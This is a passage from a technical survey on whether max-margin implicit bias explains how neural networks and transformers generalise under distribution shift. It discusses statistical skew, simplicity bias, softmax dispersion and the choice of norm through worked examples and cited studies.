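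*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* reports the closest result, which is that concentrated attention can make a model fragile. In one experiment, every token in a sequence revealed the label on its own, yet an adversary could easily reverse the prediction of a transformer with one layer and one head by replacing a single token. Adding heads and layers reduced this effect, because different heads attended to different tokens. In the paper's simplified theory, attention concentrates on the token whose value vector contributes most to the correct answer at the start of training. The experiment doesn't show that training concentrates attention on spurious tokens over others, because all the tokens were equally informative.

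*SSA* (2025) attributes failures of in-context learning under distribution shift to the softmax. When nearly all the attention falls on one token, relevant or not, the model can't combine information from many examples in its prompt. In *SSA*, this concentration comes from unusually large inputs at test time, rather than from growing weights as in the max-margin theorems. The explanation doesn't depend on the direction of the trained weights.

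*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) identifies the image patches that most influence a prediction and checks whether they lie inside the box that marks the object. This could show that a model relies on the background, but not why it does.

The max-margin theorems might be linked to failure on new distributions as follows. Suppose each training sequence contains an invariant token with a score of 1 and a spurious token whose score is 2 in most sequences and −2 in the rest. The optimal token is the spurious one in most sequences and the invariant one in the others. If the token vectors have enough dimensions, attention can separate any such choice of tokens from the rest, perhaps by using incidental features to tell the two kinds of sequence apart. Those features would not indicate which token to select in a new sequence. If attention selected the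 spurious token there and its score was −2, the answer would be wrong.

This would be the attention counterpart of a shortcut combined with memorised noise. A proof would have to show that training the output head gives spurious tokens the highest scores in most sequences, and that the max-margin separation then ranks them first in new sequences too. The second part is not obvious even in the sketch, because the minority sequences also constrain the attention weights, and training on a large enough variety of them could make attention select the invariant token.

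## The view that something other than the margin does the explaining

Some researchers treat the variety of the training data as the main reason a model learns one rule rather than another, and not only as a limit on the harm that margin maximisation can cause. Others credit a preference for simple functions, or argue that most networks that fit the training data generalise, regardless of how they are found. Several of these explanations are compatible with a margin account, because they describe what determines the max-margin solution.

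### Diverse training sequences

In the task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, a trigger token appears twice among random tokens, and after the second trigger the model must repeat the token that followed the first. In training, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger and another $\ell$ come between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer is at position $\ell + 2$ and the second trigger at position $2\ell + 3$. A model can work out the answer's position from the second trigger's position, but this shortcut fails when the two stretches of irrelevant tokens differ in length. It can instead use an induction head, which looks for the token that came after the earlier trigger.

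The researchers kept the architecture and the training procedure fixed and varied the distribution of $\ell$. They analysed a one-layer transformer whose input vectors include the identity of the previous token. After one large gradient step on the value matrix and one on the attention weights, the attention weights contain two kinds of association. One links the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer. Its strength for each length is roughly proportional to $q_\ell/\ell$, where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with that length. The other links a trigger to any token that comes right after the same trigger. This link is the same at every length, so the contributions from all lengths add up. The strongest shortcut, relative to the induction head, therefore has a strength of about

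$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

which the paper calls the max-sum ratio.

The ratio is 1 if $\ell$ is always 3, and 0.27 if the lengths are spread evenly from 3 to 8. It falls to 0.20 if they are spread evenly from 10 to 15, because the values of $1/\ell$ are closer together. With $N$ different triggers, each appears in one sequence in $N$, so its link is $N$ times weaker and the threshold is of order $1/N$. The paper proves that the model handles all unequal lengths correctly when $R$ is below one value of this order, and fails on some sequences when $R$ is above another. A three-layer transformer trained with a standard optimiser showed a similar but more gradual transition.

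Someone who favours the margin can reply that diverse data also change the max-margin solution. Suppose training includes every combination of $K$ lengths and $N$ triggers. Suppose also that attention has one weight, $a$, for each length's positional link and one, $b$, for each trigger's link. The correct token's lead over the irrelevant ones is then $a + b$, and the max-margin problem is to minimise $Ka^2 + Nb^2$ subject to $a + b \ge 1$. The solution is

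$$a = \frac{N}{K+N}, \qquad b = \frac{K}{K+N}.$$

When the shortcut points to the wrong token in a test sequence, that token gets a logit of $a$ and the correct token gets $b$. The max-margin solution therefore switches from the shortcut to the induction head once there are more lengths than triggers.

In this simplified version, the margin predicts the same kind of transition as the theorem, but the max-margin solution depends only on which lengths occur, while the max-sum ratio also depends on how often they occur. If $q_\ell$ is proportional to $\ell$ for lengths from 1 to $K$, the ratio is $1/K$ and both explanations predict a transition at a $K$ of order $N$. If the lengths from 1 to $K$ are equally common, the ratio falls only as $1/\log K$. The theorem then requires $K$ to be exponential in $N$, while the max-margin solution still requires only that $K$ exceed $N$. Training for a long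 time with different length frequencies could distinguish the two explanations. The paper's experiments drew lengths evenly from a range, and its proof covers only the first gradient steps, so neither shows what the limiting solution would do.

### Easy examples in reinforcement learning

The choice of training data matters even more in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, where the reward depends only on the final answer. The input lists the links of two chains of $n$ points in any order, followed by a starting point, and the model must output the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It can output other points before its final answer. The model gets nearly full reward if it follows the chain link by link, but also if it moves back and forth along the chain until it reaches the end.

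The paper proves that if a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, training finds the direct method in time polynomial in $n$, and the model steps forward with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem also assumes that no training problems are of intermediate length, but experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of $n$ away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time exponential in $n$. On such long problems, an untrained model almost always makes a long jump to another part of the graph and is then equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good.

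Success on longer chains follows from symmetry. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's behaviour depends only on its probabilities of stepping forward, stepping back and switching chains, and these are the same at every point. A model that learns to step forward near the end of a chain will therefore also step forward when it is far from the end.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations, and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Accuracy was 52.9% after training only on problems of that complexity and 96.2% after training on complexities from 1 to 15. It was still 91.6% after training on complexities from 1 to 10, which excluded the test complexity. In a further experiment, the researchers held fixed the number of complexity levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget. Easy examples still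 helped, so the benefit didn't come from diversity alone. Training only on very easy problems failed.

The max-margin theorems barely apply to this result, because they compare solutions that all fit the training data. The model that saw only hard problems never learned to solve them, and its training loss levelled off at a poor solution. The successful model did settle on one of two methods that would both earn high reward, but the proof tracks the three probabilities without using a margin. The result is consistent with the theorems, but they clearly don't explain the generalisation to longer problems.

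### Simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) pose a more direct challenge in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, where they argue that networks rely on the simplest feature available even when using other features would widen the margin.

In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, a single threshold on the first feature separates the classes. In every other feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which removed its relation to the label. With one simple feature and 249 banded ones, shuffling all the banded features did not change how well the network's scores separated the classes, but shuffling the simple feature alone reduced the separation to chance.

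They found the same pattern with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. These networks would fail if the digits stopped matching the photographs. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the class with only 95% accuracy and the banded features still predicted it perfectly, yet the networks again used the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this kind of evidence comes from partly synthetic datasets, where features are easier to define.

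A classifier that averaged $d$ features would put its boundary at a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$ from the examples, while one that uses a single feature keeps the distance constant as $d$ grows. The results therefore contradict the idea that training puts the boundary as far as possible from the inputs. It is less clear whether they also contradict the max-margin theorems for networks, because those theorems measure the margin relative to the norm of the weights.

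The two measures favour different boundaries on the dataset that Shah and colleagues used for their theorem. Apart from noise, it has positive examples at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and negative examples at $(-1, 0)$. A straight boundary that uses only the first feature, which is the simple one, lies at a distance of 1 from every example, while a bent boundary that uses both features can lie about 1.12 away. However, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can raise the scores of the positive examples with units that all point along $(1, 0)$, each of which raises both scores. To use the second feature, it would need some units that point along $(1, 1)$ and others that point along $(1, -1)$, and each unit would raise the score of only one positive point. With the output weights fixed, as in the theorem, reaching a margin of 1 this way doubles the squared norm of these units.

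If we leave out the noise features, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 are therefore zero on the second feature. If half of the $k$ hidden units have positive output weights and half negative, the weight on the first feature has size $2/\sqrt{k}$ in every unit. Shah and colleagues proved that training reaches the same value, apart from corrections that shrink as the number of features grows. Relative to the norm of the weights, the simple solution is thus also the max-margin one, although they present the theorem as a case where training finds a simpler solution instead of one with a larger margin.

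Their theorem is also a weak test of the limit that training converges to. It covers a constant number of steps on the hinge loss, which is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1, so the loss doesn't make the weights keep growing. The max-margin solution is much harder to calculate for the datasets with many banded features, but those experiments could still show a real conflict with the theorems if another network that fits the data had a larger margin relative to its norm than the trained one.

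### Low-degree functions

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, define simplicity precisely enough to predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike any in training. Their inputs are strings of bits with values of 1 or −1. Every function of these strings is a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. The min-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. Exactly one such function exists for any choice of inputs left out of training.

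Suppose a model must learn the majority vote of three people, but the first two never both vote −1 in training. The majority function is

$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3),$$

which has degree 3. On the training inputs, it agrees with the degree-2 function

$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3).$$

When the first two inputs are −1 and the third is 1, the degree-2 function gives 1, although the majority is −1. The theory predicts this mistake before anyone trains the model, which most explanations of failure under distribution shift can't do.

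Abbe and colleagues tested predictions of this kind by training small transformers on three functions of 15 bits, each with some inputs left out. Averaged over ten runs, the learned functions were very close to the min-degree interpolators. This tendency was weaker in ordinary fully connected networks, and very large learning rates could also weaken it.

The same idea explains why a model can fail on strings that contain more −1s than any training string. The parity of $d$ bits is their product, which has degree $d$. If no training string contains more than $r$ −1s, with $r$ less than $d$, some function of degree at most $r$ matches the parity on every training string. For two bits and $r = 1$, this function is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. It gives −3 when both bits are −1, but the parity is 1. A model biased towards low-degree functions learns such a function and fails on the unseen strings, even with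 unlimited data from the training distribution.

This explanation is partly a consequence of norm minimisation. One of Abbe and colleagues' theorems covers random features models, in which the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights are trained. Gradient descent from zero on a squared loss finds the exact fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. High-degree products are only weakly present in the random features, so representing them takes large output weights. For suitable activation functions and many input bits, the smallest-norm fit is therefore close to the min-degree interpolator. The max-margin problem also minimises a norm, but under different constraints.

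In such models, a small norm favours low-degree functions, so low degree isn't a rival cause. This preference depends on the architecture. If each hidden unit squares its input, a single bit and a product of two bits need output weights of about the same size, so the preference for degree 1 over degree 2 disappears. In the theorems on linear networks, the preference instead comes from small initial weights, which make the network learn a constant term first. No theorem covers the transformers in the experiments, so it's unclear which explanation applies to them, if either does.

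### Solutions found without gradient descent

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports the common belief that the implicit bias of gradient-based training is a key reason networks generalise. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks without gradients.

One method used by Chiang and colleagues draws all the weights at random, repeatedly, until a draw classifies every training example correctly. Another searches by trial and error. They found that both gave test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a random sample of the examples at each step. The comparison covered only small training sets, where such methods are practical, and it measured accuracy on ordinary test data rather than shifted data.

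Some networks fit the training data but generalise badly. In a talk on the paper, Chiang and colleagues showed small networks that fitted 11 training examples but failed on five test examples, because the loss rewarded both. Ordinary training didn't find such networks. The researchers argue that this is because good solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so almost any search finds a good one.

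Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of this for networks with ReLU units and continuous weights. They considered a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights come uniformly at random from all the bounded settings that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can produce the true labels, then with high probability the large one has an error rate of at most order

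$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network can compute the small network's function in a great many ways, so settings that do so fill far more volume than those that generalise badly. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the network has about 9 million weights. Nobody could run this random draw in practice. It shows that good performance on new data from the training distribution doesn't require an optimiser that prefers good solutions.

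These results contradict the claim that such performance depends on gradient descent maximising the margin, but they don't show that margins are irrelevant. In Madhow and Wang's proof, a function occupies volume in weight space only if small changes to the weights leave it unchanged, and larger margins allow larger changes before a prediction flips. Random search may therefore tend to find solutions with large margins, even though it doesn't maximise them.

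The volume of good solutions explains much less under distribution shift. For the four points in the first example, a random weight vector separates the training data about 35% of the time. The separating directions span 127 degrees, with the max-margin direction exactly in the middle. If the sign of the first coordinate then flips, about 29% of the separating directions classify every point correctly, 29% get every point wrong, and 42% get half of them right. A volume-based explanation would need an argument that most of the volume consists of functions that also behave well outside the training distribution, and Madhow and Wang's theorem doesn't guarantee this.

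### Whether a preference can explain generalisation by itself

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) raises a difficulty for all explanations of this form. Dauber, Feder and colleagues studied SGD on convex losses, where standard theory already guarantees that it generalises, and asked whether some regulariser could explain why. A regulariser is a function that assigns each solution a penalty, as the norm does in the max-margin problem.

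Their simplest construction shows why no single regulariser can work for every problem. Gradient descent starts at $(0, 0)$, and the solutions with zero loss are the points $(\alpha, 1)$ with $\alpha \ge 0$. The nearest solution is $(0, 1)$, but the loss is slanted so that the first step points along $(0.5, 1)$, and with very small steps the path ends near $(0.19, 1)$. In a second problem, every point $(\alpha, 1)$ is a solution and the loss isn't slanted, so gradient descent ends at $(0, 1)$. Both end points have zero loss in both problems, so a regulariser that explained both choices would have to give them the same penalty, and no solution could have a lower one. Strongly convex regularisers, such as the squared norm, can't do this, because some point between the two would have a lower penalty. Dauber and colleagues extended the argument to all regularisers that meet some mild conditions.

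One could instead choose a different regulariser for each data distribution. Dauber and colleagues tested this idea strictly, by considering all the solutions whose training loss and penalty are no higher than those of the solution SGD found. If the regulariser explains generalisation, every solution in this set should generalise, without further facts about the problem. They constructed a distribution for which no regulariser passes this test, as long as the number of parameters isn't too small relative to the number of examples. With at least constant probability, the set is so large that fitting the training data and keeping the penalty low don't together guarantee generalisation.

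Dauber and colleagues' result leaves the max-margin theorems intact, because those concern particular losses on separable data, where the limiting direction is known. Their standard is also deliberately strict. It requires the set of solutions to generalise on any convex problem, not just the one SGD was solving, so it rules out explanations that combine a regulariser with facts about the task. Huang and colleagues' analysis of out-of-context reasoning is one such explanation, since it depends on the groups in the data as well as the nuclear norm. The result does support the view that a margin account should include such facts, and the four-point example gives a further reason to include them under distribution shift.

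## Whether trained models get close to the maximum margin

Explanations based on the margin usually describe the solution that training approaches as the number of steps goes to infinity. Real training stops after finitely many steps, usually includes some weight decay, and often uses data that the model cannot fit perfectly. A model that stops far from the max-margin solution may behave quite differently from it. We can calculate the size of this difference for the four-point dataset.

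### How slowly the direction settles

For linear classifiers on separable data, Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss after $t$ steps of gradient descent is at most of order $1/t$. For almost every dataset, the distance between the normalised weights and the max-margin direction is at most of order $1/\log t$, and the normalised margin approaches its maximum at the same rate. They constructed an example in which convergence is no faster than this.

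If the distance to the max-margin direction is proportional to $1/\log t$, halving it means squaring the number of steps. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes a total of a million steps, and halving it again takes $10^{12}$. The loss falls much faster, so it is a poor guide to progress. Cutting the loss from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ brings the weights only about three times closer to that direction.

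Soudry and colleagues suggest that this may be why it helps to keep training when the loss is already tiny, since the margin may still be growing substantially. It also means that a loss near zero is no evidence that a model has reached the maximum-margin solution.

### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on their four-point dataset by gradient descent with the logistic loss. The spurious feature here equals $y$ for a share $p$ of the examples and $-y$ for the rest. The max-margin solution ignores this feature, but the trained classifier used it, and even after long training the feature's share of the weights seemed to stall at a level that rose with $p$. They call the cause a statistical skew because it comes from how many examples lie at each point, whereas a geometric skew comes from where the points lie.

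The skew appears at the start of training. If the weights start at zero, every example has the same loss and an equal influence on the first step, so that step points along the average of $yx$, which is $(1,\ 2p - 1)$. With $p = 0.9$, the first step gives the spurious feature 0.8 times as much weight as the invariant one. The loss then falls faster on the majority than on the minority, so the minority's share of the gradient grows. Eventually the two groups' effects on the spurious weight nearly cancel, and that weight stops growing.

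For the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the whole course of training:

$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the spurious weight rises towards $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that later gradients slowly remove the spurious component, but in this solution the spurious weight never falls. The invariant weight merely outgrows it, at the rate of $\ln t$. The table shows the ratio $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$ that follows from the two equations.

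| $p$ | $t = 100$ | $t = 10^4$ | $t = 10^6$ | $t = 10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.261 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| 0.99 | 0.656 | 0.302 | 0.188 | 0.088 |

With the step size of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used in their simulation, reaching $t = 10^6$ would take a billion steps. The average loss would then be about $10^{-6}$. The ratio is below 0.05 by $t = 100$ when $p = 0.6$, but not until $t$ exceeds $10^{20}$ when $p = 0.99$.

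They also proved a general version for the exponential loss. It covers the class of easy tasks from their work on geometric skew, provided that the invariant features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority of the training set. The spurious feature's contribution to the score, relative to that of the invariant features, is then at most of order

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

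A lower bound also shrinks as $1/\ln t$ and increases with $p$. Both bounds are zero when $p$ is one half, so there is no statistical skew without a correlation.

On the four points, reversing the correlation alone causes no errors if the ratio is below 1, because the invariant feature still determines the prediction. With $p = 0.99$ and $t = 10^6$, the spurious feature would have to reverse and become more than 5.3 times as large before the classifier made a mistake. Statistical skew therefore reduces the size of the shift that a model can tolerate without making errors.

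Training longer moves the classifier towards a solution that uses the spurious feature if the data has geometric skew, but away from such solutions if the data has only statistical skew. In the second case, any failure comes from not having maximised the margin enough. Real datasets probably have both skews, so a model's reliance on the spurious feature doesn't show which skew caused it.

### Duplicating the majority

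To separate the two effects in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues changed how often examples occurred without adding any new ones. They made two copies of 30,000 images of handwritten digits and gave each image a second channel, with its pixels either all on or all off. This channel matched the digit's class in one copy and did not match it in the other, so in this control set it was uncorrelated with the class. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one.

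Duplicates add no new constraints to the max-margin problem, so both datasets have the same max-margin solutions. Yet fully connected networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the extra channel, losing more accuracy when its brightness or its correlation with the class changed. These networks took 5.5 times as many steps, because the duplicated set was 5.5 times as large and the number of passes through the data was the same. According to the theory, the extra steps should have reduced the reliance, so they can't explain the difference.

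This is good evidence that frequencies matter in trained networks, but weaker evidence that the networks were converging to a solution that ignores the extra channel. A deep network can converge to many different KKT points, and the duplicates may have changed which one it was approaching. A similar experiment with a ResNet and coloured lines on CIFAR-10 gave the same result, though even the control network was somewhat sensitive to the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that neural networks also fail for reasons that the linear theory doesn't cover.

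### Weight decay and other losses

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay as a remedy for statistical skew, arguing that it speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. However, Soudry and colleagues point out that minimising a loss with a fixed penalty on the norm generally does not give a max-margin solution. The minimum approaches one only as the penalty goes to zero.

Suppose we train on the four points with $p = 0.99$, adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the exponential loss, until the weights stop changing. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant one ends at 0.33 for $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and at 0.21 for $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. Training without the penalty passes through the same ratios at about $t = 5{,}000$ and $t = 280{,}000$. A fixed amount of weight decay therefore has much the same effect here as stopping early, however long training continues. Oversampling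 the minority, which Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest, removes the statistical skew, but it requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

The logarithmic rate also depends on the loss. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analysed a linear classifier trained on the squared loss, with a new example at every step. The inputs came from two Gaussian clouds, and an input's cloud predicted its label 90% of the time. The classifier learned this spurious rule first and the true one later.

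The two stages take very different amounts of time. In their example, the formulas give time constants of about 0.12 for the spurious rule and 20 for the true one, with time measured as examples divided by features. With 1,000 features, that is about 120 and 20,000 examples. As with the four points, the component along the spurious direction settles early and the rest of the weights then outgrow it. But here they do so exponentially fast, because the gradient of the squared loss doesn't fade as the classifier becomes more confident.

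A model trained on only a few thousand examples would rely on the shortcut under either loss. Training ten times longer would greatly reduce this reliance under the squared loss, but only slightly under the logistic loss. Jain and colleagues argue that limited compute may keep trained models far from their asymptotic solutions, so studies of the limit alone may not apply to them. Their analysis doesn't test the max-margin theorems, because it uses a different loss and never repeats an example.

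### Longer inputs

Stopping early also affects how attention handles inputs longer than those in training. Suppose that the logit of the optimal token exceeds every other logit by at least $m$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens. Its attention weight is then at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (T-1)e^{-m}},$$

and exactly this if all the other tokens tie. A lead of 5 gives a weight of 0.91 in a sequence of 16 tokens, but if the added tokens also trail by exactly 5, the weight is only 0.13 at 1,000 tokens. Each irrelevant token gets very little attention, but together they get most of it. To guarantee a weight of 0.9, the lead must be about 9.1 at 1,000 tokens and 11.9 at 16,384.

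In the max-margin theorems for attention, the lead $m$ grows without bound, so enough training would make it large enough for any given sequence length. When gradient descent trains attention directly with a fixed head, its steps shrink in proportion to $e^{-m}$, so $m$ grows as $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Keeping the same attention weight on sequences ten times as long therefore takes roughly ten times as many steps. Normalised gradient descent, for which Vasudeva and colleagues proved faster rates, needs only a fixed number of extra steps for each tenfold increase in length.

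*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in any transformer with fixed parameters, a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and softmax attention over the whole input, attention must disperse as the input grows. The highest and lowest logits in such a transformer differ by at most some $\delta$ that doesn't depend on the input's length. No token in an input of $T$ tokens can then get an attention weight above $e^{\delta}/T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows. This is compatible with the max-margin theorems, which hold the length fixed while the parameters grow.

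They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

They also measured the spread $\delta$ in two larger open language models from 2024 processing about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across attention heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. The optimal token's lead over the others can't exceed the spread, so the spread limits how sharp attention can be. With a spread of 5.69, no token among 4,000 can get more than 7% of the attention. But some heads had much larger spreads, up to 14.78 in Gemma 2B, which is enough to put nearly all the attention on one token. Many heads may also not need to select a single token.

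Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why the spreads stay small. Errors in the training labels prevent weights from growing without limit, and the gradient shrinks once attention is sharp enough for the training data. The shrinking gradient is also why the lead grows only as $\log t$. They also prove that the spread can't exceed a quantity proportional to the product of the spectral norms of the key and query matrices. Weight decay keeps these norms small, so it limits how long an input can be before attention disperses.

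One remedy they tested is adaptive temperature, which divides the logits by a number below 1 when attention is too spread out. This multiplies every lead by the same factor, which is equivalent to scaling up the attention weights without changing their direction. Applying it to the small model after training raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. The improvements are statistically significant but small.

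They explain that sharper attention isn't always better. When the wrong item has the highest logit, sharpening attention makes the answer worse. Longer training in the same direction would have the same drawback.

Adaptive temperature helped more when the model was fine-tuned with it. Gemma 2B fine-tuned with it on thirty algorithmic tasks did better on nearly all of them than the same model fine-tuned without it. Veličković and colleagues still regard it as an ad hoc fix, because attention with any positive temperature eventually disperses. They would prefer architectures that don't rely entirely on softmax, though they acknowledge these have been less successful at scale. Sigmoid attention avoids dispersion but makes it harder to rank items, and attention that selects exactly one token is hard to train.

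*SSA* also proposes replacing the softmax, but to keep attention from collapsing onto one token when inputs are unusually large. Larger attention weights would reduce the opposite problem, dispersion on long inputs, but would make this collapse worse, so moving further along the max-margin direction wouldn't improve attention under every shift.

### Text with several valid continuations

Pre-training on text departs from the theorems more fundamentally than stopping early does. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, points out that the same context often appears in a training corpus with different next words. "She is excellent at her role as a" might continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". No model can give all of these a probability of 1, so the loss can't reach zero. Its lower limit is the entropy of the continuations in the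 training data, which measures how unpredictable they are.

Thrampoulidis shows that two conditions replace separability in a linear model that predicts the next token from fixed context vectors. The loss can approach its lower limit if both can be met. One setting of the weights must reproduce the relative frequencies of the tokens that followed each context. Another must give those tokens equal logits and put them at least 1 above every token that never followed the context. He calls data that meet the second condition NTP-separable, after next-token prediction.

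Suppose "doctor" followed a context six times and "lawyer" three times. Under gradient descent, the difference between their logits converges to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the gap between these two words and a word that never followed the context, such as "run", grows without bound in a max-margin direction. Li, Huang and colleagues found a similar division between finite and growing weights in attention.

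The growing part is less obviously desirable for text than for classification. If "surgeon" never followed the context in the training data, training to the limit would drive its probability to zero too, even though it is a good continuation. Stopping early may work better on new text than reaching the maximum margin.

It is also doubtful that large language models could reach this limit in pre-training. Both conditions are sure to hold if the context vectors are linearly independent, but then each vector must have at least as many entries as there are distinct contexts. Large corpora contain far more distinct contexts than the vectors have entries. The conditions could still hold without linear independence, especially since real models also learn the context vectors, but the linear analysis doesn't show that they do.

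Pre-training also usually passes over most of its data only a few times. The first time a model sees a text, it hasn't yet been fitted to it, so its loss measures how well it predicts unseen text. Pre-training is therefore closer to Jain and colleagues' setting, where every step uses a new example, than to repeated training on a fixed dataset. This makes the max-margin theorems a poor description of pre-training as a whole, though they might apply to passages that occur many times.

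### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning comes closer to the theorems' assumptions. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning pairs each context with a single target token, as in ordinary classification. The usual loss then keeps widening the gap between the target's probability and those of the other tokens, whereas a loss that only requires a certain margin would stop once the model reached that margin. After repeated passes, a large model can often fit a small dataset almost perfectly, so the data are separable in practice and the loss can get close to zero.

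However, fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights, and the starting point is negligible in the theorems only because the weights eventually grow much larger than it. In a linear model with a max-margin solution of norm 1 and starting weights of norm 100, the component learned in fine-tuning becomes as large as the starting weights only when $\log t$ reaches 100, after about $10^{43}$ steps. A fine-tuned model can therefore have a tiny training loss while its weights still point mostly in their original direction.

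The starting weights can matter even more on shifted data. Gradient descent changes a linear classifier's weights only by adding combinations of the training inputs, so any component of the weights at right angles to all those inputs never changes. This component has no effect on the training examples, but it can determine the prediction for a test input that is not a combination of them. To predict how a fine-tuned model generalises, we would need to know what it learned before fine-tuning as well as the max-margin solution for the fine-tuning data.

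### Measuring how close a model gets

Measurements can help show whether these limits matter in practice. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that theoretical ideas should lead to predictions that researchers can look for in modern models, and uses the max-margin theorems as an example. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the normalised margin in its last hidden layer should keep increasing, and the direction of its final classifier should move closer to the max-margin solution for that layer's features.

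He cites Lyu and Li's work on small image networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as evidence for this pattern, but we can't infer from it whether large transformers behave the same way. Simulations of attention use setups closer to those in the theorems than to those used in practice. Even in these simulations, training doesn't always get close to the max-margin solution, as *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* shows.

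A language model fine-tuned on a small dataset would be a reasonable choice for the test, because it can reach zero training error. Diaz-Rodriguez also recommends testing a case where the idea predicts a weaker effect. One could repeat the training using a loss with a polynomial tail, for which the theory no longer predicts convergence to the max-margin solution. If the alignment improved just as much, the max-margin mechanism would not be the cause.

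Even a high cosine similarity with the max-margin solution doesn't determine how a model behaves under distribution shift. For the four points with $p = 0.99$, the weights at $t = 10^6$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the spurious feature has 19% as much weight as the invariant one. The average correlation of 0.987 in Li, Huang and colleagues' simulations would allow a stray component 16% as large as the rest. Whether such a component does any harm depends on how much the test data vary along it, so a useful experiment would also measure the weight on known spurious features.

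## Which norm the margin is measured in, and why it matters

Longer training brings a classifier closer to a max-margin solution, but that solution depends on the norm. The $\ell_2$ norm used so far applies to gradient descent on a linear classifier. Other optimisers lead to other norms, and rescaling a feature has the same effect as changing the norm. Anyone who uses the margin to explain behaviour under distribution shift therefore has to specify the norm and justify the choice.

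### The same data in different units

Take the two-feature dataset on which the max-margin classifier failed when the spurious feature flipped, and shrink that feature tenfold. The majority examples now lie at $y(1, 0.2)$ and the minority at $y(5, -0.2)$, so the constraints are

$$w_1 + 0.2w_2 \ge 1, \qquad 5w_1 - 0.2w_2 \ge 1.$$

The table shows the smallest weights that satisfy them under three norms. The last two columns give the margin of the majority examples after the spurious feature flips, first with the feature at its training size and then at ten times that size.

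| Norm | What it measures | Max-margin weights | Margin after the flip | Margin after a tenfold flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | sum of the absolute weights | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\ell_2$ | square root of the sum of squares | (0.96, 0.19) | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest absolute weight | (0.83, 0.83) | 0.67 | −0.83 |

Under the $\ell_1$ norm, a unit of weight adds the same amount to the norm on either feature, but it raises the majority's margin five times as much on the invariant one, so the spurious feature gets no weight. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the weights are proportional to the sizes of the features. The $\ell_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest weight, so the second weight can rise until it equals the first without increasing the norm.

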